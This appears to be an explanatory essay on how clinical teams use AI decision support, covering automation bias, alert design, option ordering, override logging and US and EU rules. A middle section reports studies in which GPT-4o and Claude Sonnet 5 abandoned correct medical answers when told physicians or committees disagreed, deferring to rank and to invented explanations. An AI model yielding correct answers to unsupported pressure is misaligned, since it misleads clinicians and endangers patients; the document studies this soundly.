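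In another 4.3% of cases, the clinicians and the AI are both wrong and no alert appears. That share rises to 10.2% if one case in five misleads both, as in the later version of the example (the author's calculation). Team members could easily take the absence of an alert as confirmation. A hospital would need to review some of the cases without alerts to find out how often these shared errors occur.

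Cancer treatment has more than two options, and several may be acceptable, so someone must also decide which differences between the software's recommendation and the team's deserve an alert. If the software agrees with the team on 70% to 90% of patients and every disagreement triggers an alert, a meeting about 20 patients would have two to six. Discussing each one for a few minutes could take up a large part of an hour-long meeting.

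A milder approach is to make the output less prominent. Zheng and colleagues describe a design by Yang and colleagues that placed a model's predictions in the corner of the slides used at experts' decision meetings. Clinicians received the design well, but it doesn't preserve independent judgement, because anyone at the meeting can still read the predictions before speaking.

### Removing or varying the ranking

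Even when software does not rank its options, team members can favour the one listed first. Varying the order between members would keep this bias from steering them all towards the same option. Each member would still tend to favour whichever option came first, and the order would no longer convey the algorithm's information about which option was best.

Suppose three clinicians choose among three treatments, one of which is right. Each picks the first treatment listed 30% of the time, whatever it is, and otherwise judges alone with 70% accuracy. The author calculates how often at least two of them choose correctly:

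| What the clinicians see | At least two are right |
|---|---|
| No list | 78% |
| The same ranking, with the right treatment first in 80% of cases | 81% |
| The same arbitrary order | 62% |
| A different treatment first for each clinician | 63% |

Varying the order is slightly better than giving everyone the same arbitrary order, such as an alphabetical one. It is much worse than a good ranking, and also worse than no list. The 30% is invented, and a real team without a majority would keep talking, so disagreement would do less harm than in this example. Still, the example suggests varying the order only for treatments that the algorithm scores almost equally.

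There is also a practical problem, because a shared screen shows everyone the same order. Members would have to read their own versions beforehand, and "the second option" would then mean something different to each of them.

Another possible safeguard is to leave out the AI's recommendation. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought more analytically when an AI gave explanations without a recommendation. However, the trauma clinicians who saw only information were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

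### Someone to argue the other side

A chair can ask one member to argue against the treatment most members favour. This gives a junior colleague permission to disagree and takes a minute or two. But colleagues know the chair assigned the role, so they may not take the objection seriously.

Software can also offer counterarguments. The language model that helped Córdova and colleagues' online groups did this, but it also had other tasks, so the experiment does not show how much the counterarguments contributed.

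Ma and colleagues designed an AI that debates individual parts of a decision with its user. The user first says how much each consideration should count, for example that an applicant's academic record adds 50% to the chance of admission to a graduate programme. The software compares these weights with its own, and the two discuss the evidence wherever the weights differ. Both can then change their views. A cancer team might use this method to find that it agrees with the software about a tumour but not about how well the patient would tolerate surgery.

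In a test with people who had themselves been admitted to graduate programmes, this method led to more accurate predictions than an AI that only explained its recommendation, and participants were better at judging when to rely on the AI. The researchers chose cases in which people and the AI were both right only about half the time. They think such discussion may be unnecessary when either side is very good at the task.

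The teachers in Zheng and colleagues' study valued the AI's opinions but treated it as a secondary member because it could not follow the discussion or build on what others had said. In a pilot, people felt its blunt conclusions sounded like a "reference answer", so the researchers made it express uncertainty when its confidence was low.

### An AI dissenter may give way

Newer models follow a discussion much better, but this also makes them open to persuasion. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested three models on 308 multiple-choice questions about patients. In one experiment, they returned to 216 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and told it that one physician, three physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed. Some messages named a specific wrong answer, and others said only that the model was wrong. The table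 shows how often GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer.

| Who disagreed | Named a wrong answer | Named no answer | Named a wrong answer, but said a guideline supported the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Three physicians | 22.0% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Review committee | 24.1% | 29.6% | 1.3% |

The messages gave no medical reasons. A model that yields to them is a poor source of dissent, because it is most likely to yield when colleagues are unanimous and nobody else is likely to object. Mentioning a guideline almost eliminated the problem, but the model never checked whether the guideline existed, so a false claim about a guideline might be just as effective at keeping the model from correcting a wrong answer.

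Like the older GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, showed deference to rank. It switched to a medical student's answer in 3.5% of cases where their answers differed, and to a specialist's in 14.4%. Such a model may be less useful for catching errors by the most senior doctor in a meeting than errors by anyone else.

However, a model is often right to change its answer when challenged. GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its mistakes when a message included a valid explanation of the correct answer, compared with 19.6% when the message gave only the answer. But an invented explanation also made it abandon 31.2% of its correct answers, compared with 1.2% without one. Making a model less likely to change its answers would therefore prevent some errors but leave others uncorrected.

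One remedy is to save the model's first answer, given before it receives anyone's opinion, and display it beside any later version. The team could then see that the answer had changed and ask what new fact justified the change. The model's stated confidence does little to help the team spot wrong answers. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was shown that a physician had been right about nine earlier cases. On high-risk cases with strong evidence, it then reported an average confidence of 91.5 out of 100 in its wrong decisions and 92.0 in its correct ones.

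### Several AIs at once

A hospital might consult several AIs in the hope of more reliable dissent. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave their own answer first, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and then made a final choice.

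Each adviser was right on 70% of the test cases. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. In practice, people made more accurate decisions with a small panel than with one adviser, but a larger panel did not improve accuracy further. The advisers had all learned from the same data, so their errors were probably not independent. Reading five explanations also takes more effort than reading three.

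People relied too much on a panel of AI advisers when most of the advisers agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. Giving the advisers a more human style did not increase conformity on average.

These participants were lay people deciding alone, whereas a clinical team would also have to consider its members' opinions. The results suggest that a team should see a lone dissenting answer and the reasons for it, not just the panel's majority answer. Commercial language models may rarely provide that dissent, because they often make errors on the same cases. If three models recommended the same wrong treatment, they could be more persuasive than one.

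### Training teams to challenge software

Hospitals already train staff to challenge each other. TeamSTEPPS, a programme from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes the two-challenge rule, which requires a team member with a safety concern to raise it at least twice, and to take it further if nobody acknowledges it. Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026) propose in *The AI Colleague* that the rule be extended to AI, so that questioning an algorithm becomes as routine as questioning a senior colleague's plan.

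In one example from Yuh and colleagues, a nurse reports that a patient's early-warning score suggests deterioration, but a junior doctor thinks the patient is stable. A pharmacist questions a recommendation from a drug-interaction checker, and a senior doctor asks whether the AI's output can justify an invasive procedure. The team has to settle who interprets the output, who checks it and who decides. Yuh and colleagues propose having staff rehearse such situations together and assessing what the team does, because a nurse can understand how AI works without knowing how to contradict a doctor who relies on it.

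An algorithm cannot take responsibility for answering a concern, so staff have to raise it with a person. If a nurse questions a risk score and the doctor replies that the system is usually right, the nurse would ask again, perhaps mentioning a symptom missing from the system's data. If the doctor still did not address the concern, the nurse would call someone more senior. Repeating the objection to a chatbot could do harm. When Zhu and colleagues disagreed ten times without giving a reason, GPT-4o changed a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of cases.

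Yuh and colleagues want staff to know which parts of a file came from AI. If a team mistakes a fluent AI summary for a colleague's work, it won't know what to check. Yuh and colleagues admit that calling AI a "colleague" could make people trust it more, and use the word only to draw attention to how AI affects a team.

Their paper makes a proposal but does not test it in a trial. Training takes staff away from patients and may not be enough. The Pakistani physicians still followed planted errors after 20 hours of instruction. However, that course trained individuals to evaluate a model's output, which is different from practising how to object in front of colleagues.

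### Logging dissent and overrides

Yuh and colleagues also propose that teams document and justify their decisions, including those that depart from an AI's output. Teams are already expected to record alternative opinions under New Zealand's cancer standards. If teams log the AI's answer, their own answer and any dissent, a hospital can later find out which tends to be right, and for which patients.

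A log can also help colleagues who were absent. Without a short note of the reason, the British physicians who found an unusual dose could not tell whether another doctor had chosen it or had accepted a default by accident.

Logging overrides can make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. If clinicians must give a reason only when they override the AI, a tired doctor can avoid typing by accepting its recommendation. It would be fairer to require a brief reason either way, or to require one for a random sample of all decisions. Staff may also fear that a lawyer will use a recorded override against them. Punishing people for overrides that turn out badly would discourage useful ones.

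Learning from a log takes a long time. A team that discusses 20 patients a week and overrides the AI in 10% of cases will collect about 100 overrides in a year. If 60 of them prove correct, the true rate of correct overrides could be anywhere from about 50% to 70% (author's calculation). For many treatments, nobody will know which choice was right, because each patient receives only one.

### What the US rules require

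US regulators affect these safeguards mainly by deciding which software they oversee. The FDA published its current guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance is a non-binding interpretation of a binding law. Software is exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

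For that review, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, what information it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. These details appear in the full text, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). This information would help a team notice, for example, that an algorithm had not received the latest biopsy result. The recommendations do not require anyone to form an opinion before seeing the output.

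The FDA accepts lists of options, ranked or unranked, and also accepts evidence-based order sets if clinicians can review the basis for them. In its examples, the clinician chooses orders from the set. An order that takes effect unless someone removes it leaves the clinician less to decide.

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to avoid enforcement, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). In 2026, the FDA made the exception described earlier for cases with only one clinically appropriate option. Software covered by this exception still fails one of the four criteria, so its exemption depends on the agency's policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

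Whether software is exempt also depends on time pressure and the type of data it uses. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, to help plan the operation and discuss it with the patient. The policy exempts this software, but not a version that analyses scans or one that predicts death during surgery from measurements taken almost in real time. A cancer team's software could therefore be exempt if it reads the radiologist's report but regulated if it reads the scan itself.

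The change may lead more developers to show teams a single answer, which is not clearly worse for independent judgement than a ranked list. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists' answers matched a wrong diagnosis less often when it was shown alone than when it was at the top of a list, although the comparison had serious limitations.

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. The trials with physicians described earlier would be more relevant evidence. They show that wrong advice leads to errors, but not how much of the effect is specific to automation.

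Regulators may eventually treat generative AI differently. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use it. This is a consultation, not a rule. The paper's framework has two considerations, how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach with refinements. A third consideration, relevant to teams, would be how many of the people who are supposed to check a recommendation have already seen it.

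### What the EU and professional bodies ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The article also explicitly mentions automation bias, and requires that they be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, particularly if it provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

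The Pakistani physicians' results suggest that people can be aware of a bias and still not avoid it. Article 14 also contains little about groups. With some exceptions, it requires at least two people to separately confirm a match when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, but it has no such rule for medical decisions.

Hospitals do not have to apply Article 14 yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

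TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned in the press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform of device law could remove medical devices from the AI Act. Its members have an interest in testing requirements. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the European Commission's proposal for that reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

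Doctors' organisations mostly address who should make the decision. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both want AI to support physicians without replacing their judgement. That principle doesn't cover what a team should do when a surgeon agrees with the software and a nurse does not.

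Yuh and colleagues propose adding to the core competencies of the Interprofessional Education Collaborative, a US framework for training different health professions to work together. Team members would agree in advance who interprets and checks an AI's output, tell colleagues how uncertain that output is, and handle disagreement without either deferring to the AI or dismissing it. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* similarly recommends using AI output to start a discussion, and warns that authority could otherwise shift from clinicians to developers or managers.

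### When human review makes decisions worse

All of these safeguards are based on the assumption that clinicians' judgement is worth protecting. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors challenged this assumption in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five areas: taking histories, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. If so, a physician who checks the AI may make care worse.

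Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but lowered performance compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Everett and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the AI alone scored slightly higher than physicians who used it.

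A simple formula shows how a reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A reviewer changes a share r of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a share c of its wrong answers. Accuracy after review is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c.

If an AI is right in a proportion a of cases, and a reviewer corrects a proportion c of its wrong answers but changes a proportion r of its right answers to wrong ones, the review improves accuracy only if c/r is greater than a/(1 − a). When the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors but overturns 10% of the right answers reduces accuracy from 90% to 85%.

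Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why physicians might not oversee algorithms well. People often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and experts do so most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it, as researchers have already observed among doctors performing colonoscopies.

Combining independent opinions with a formula avoids some of this loss, because one doubtful clinician cannot overturn a good answer. But if three clinicians are each right 70% of the time and all errors are independent, their unanimous disagreement should overrule the AI only when the AI is less than about 93% accurate (the author's calculation). Above that, their votes cannot improve accuracy, however carefully the team collects them.

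The evidence for the essay's prediction is weaker than these calculations might suggest. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulations, where nobody has to obtain information from a confused or frightened patient. In one comparison, an AI system from Microsoft reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians. But the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the result is little guide to how the system would compare with a specialist team.

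The essay also sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested in the essay's own evidence, so current systems may do better than its figures suggest. Its authors make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI still work best together. Two of them have commercial interests in AI care. One heads an AI clinic company, and the other is an investor in that company and OpenAI.

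### Values, accountability, rare failures and skill

Even with a perfectly accurate prognosis, a patient still has to decide whether a longer life is worth more severe side effects. This is a good reason to keep the patient, and people who know the patient, involved in the choice, but a weaker reason to have a doctor recheck a diagnosis that the AI makes more reliably. A team could accept the AI's survival estimates and still spend its meeting discussing which outcome matters most.

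Accountability is a separate problem. Epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human, and that US reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. This would give patients someone to hold responsible when a device fails. Having a doctor approve each answer would also do this, but it would harm patients if the doctor's changes made care worse on average.

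In Festor and colleagues' simulation, physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe treatments and 29% of safe ones. If stopping an unsafe treatment always fixed the problem and stopping a safe one always caused an error, their review would improve accuracy only for an AI that was right less than 74% of the time. But accuracy gives a harmless error and a fatal overdose the same weight, so the case for review is stronger when an AI's rare mistakes are very dangerous.

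The answer changes if an unsafe treatment does much more harm than wrongly stopping a safe one. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same physicians would still reduce total harm if the unsafe treatment did more than about 35 times as much damage (the author's calculation). An extreme drug overdose might be that harmful, but a slightly less suitable antibiotic probably would not be. This favours concentrating review on dangerous or unusual decisions. The JAMA essay acknowledges that models can still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests, and that in some studies physicians matched or outperformed AI on cases with atypical features.

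Emanuel and colleagues treat loss of skill as a reason to expect less from human supervision. It is also a reason to keep clinicians practising, because a hospital will need them when the software fails or a patient has a disease it was not trained on. Using AI does not have to erode skill. The Chinese trainees who had read scans with AI were more accurate on later scans without it, at least over a short period.

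Asking clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the software's gives them regular practice, but it takes time and could harm patients if clinicians then override a better answer from the software. Clinicians could instead practise on past cases with known outcomes, where mistakes harm nobody. The hospital could run its software on the same cases to find out which of the software's errors its clinicians would catch and which they would make too.
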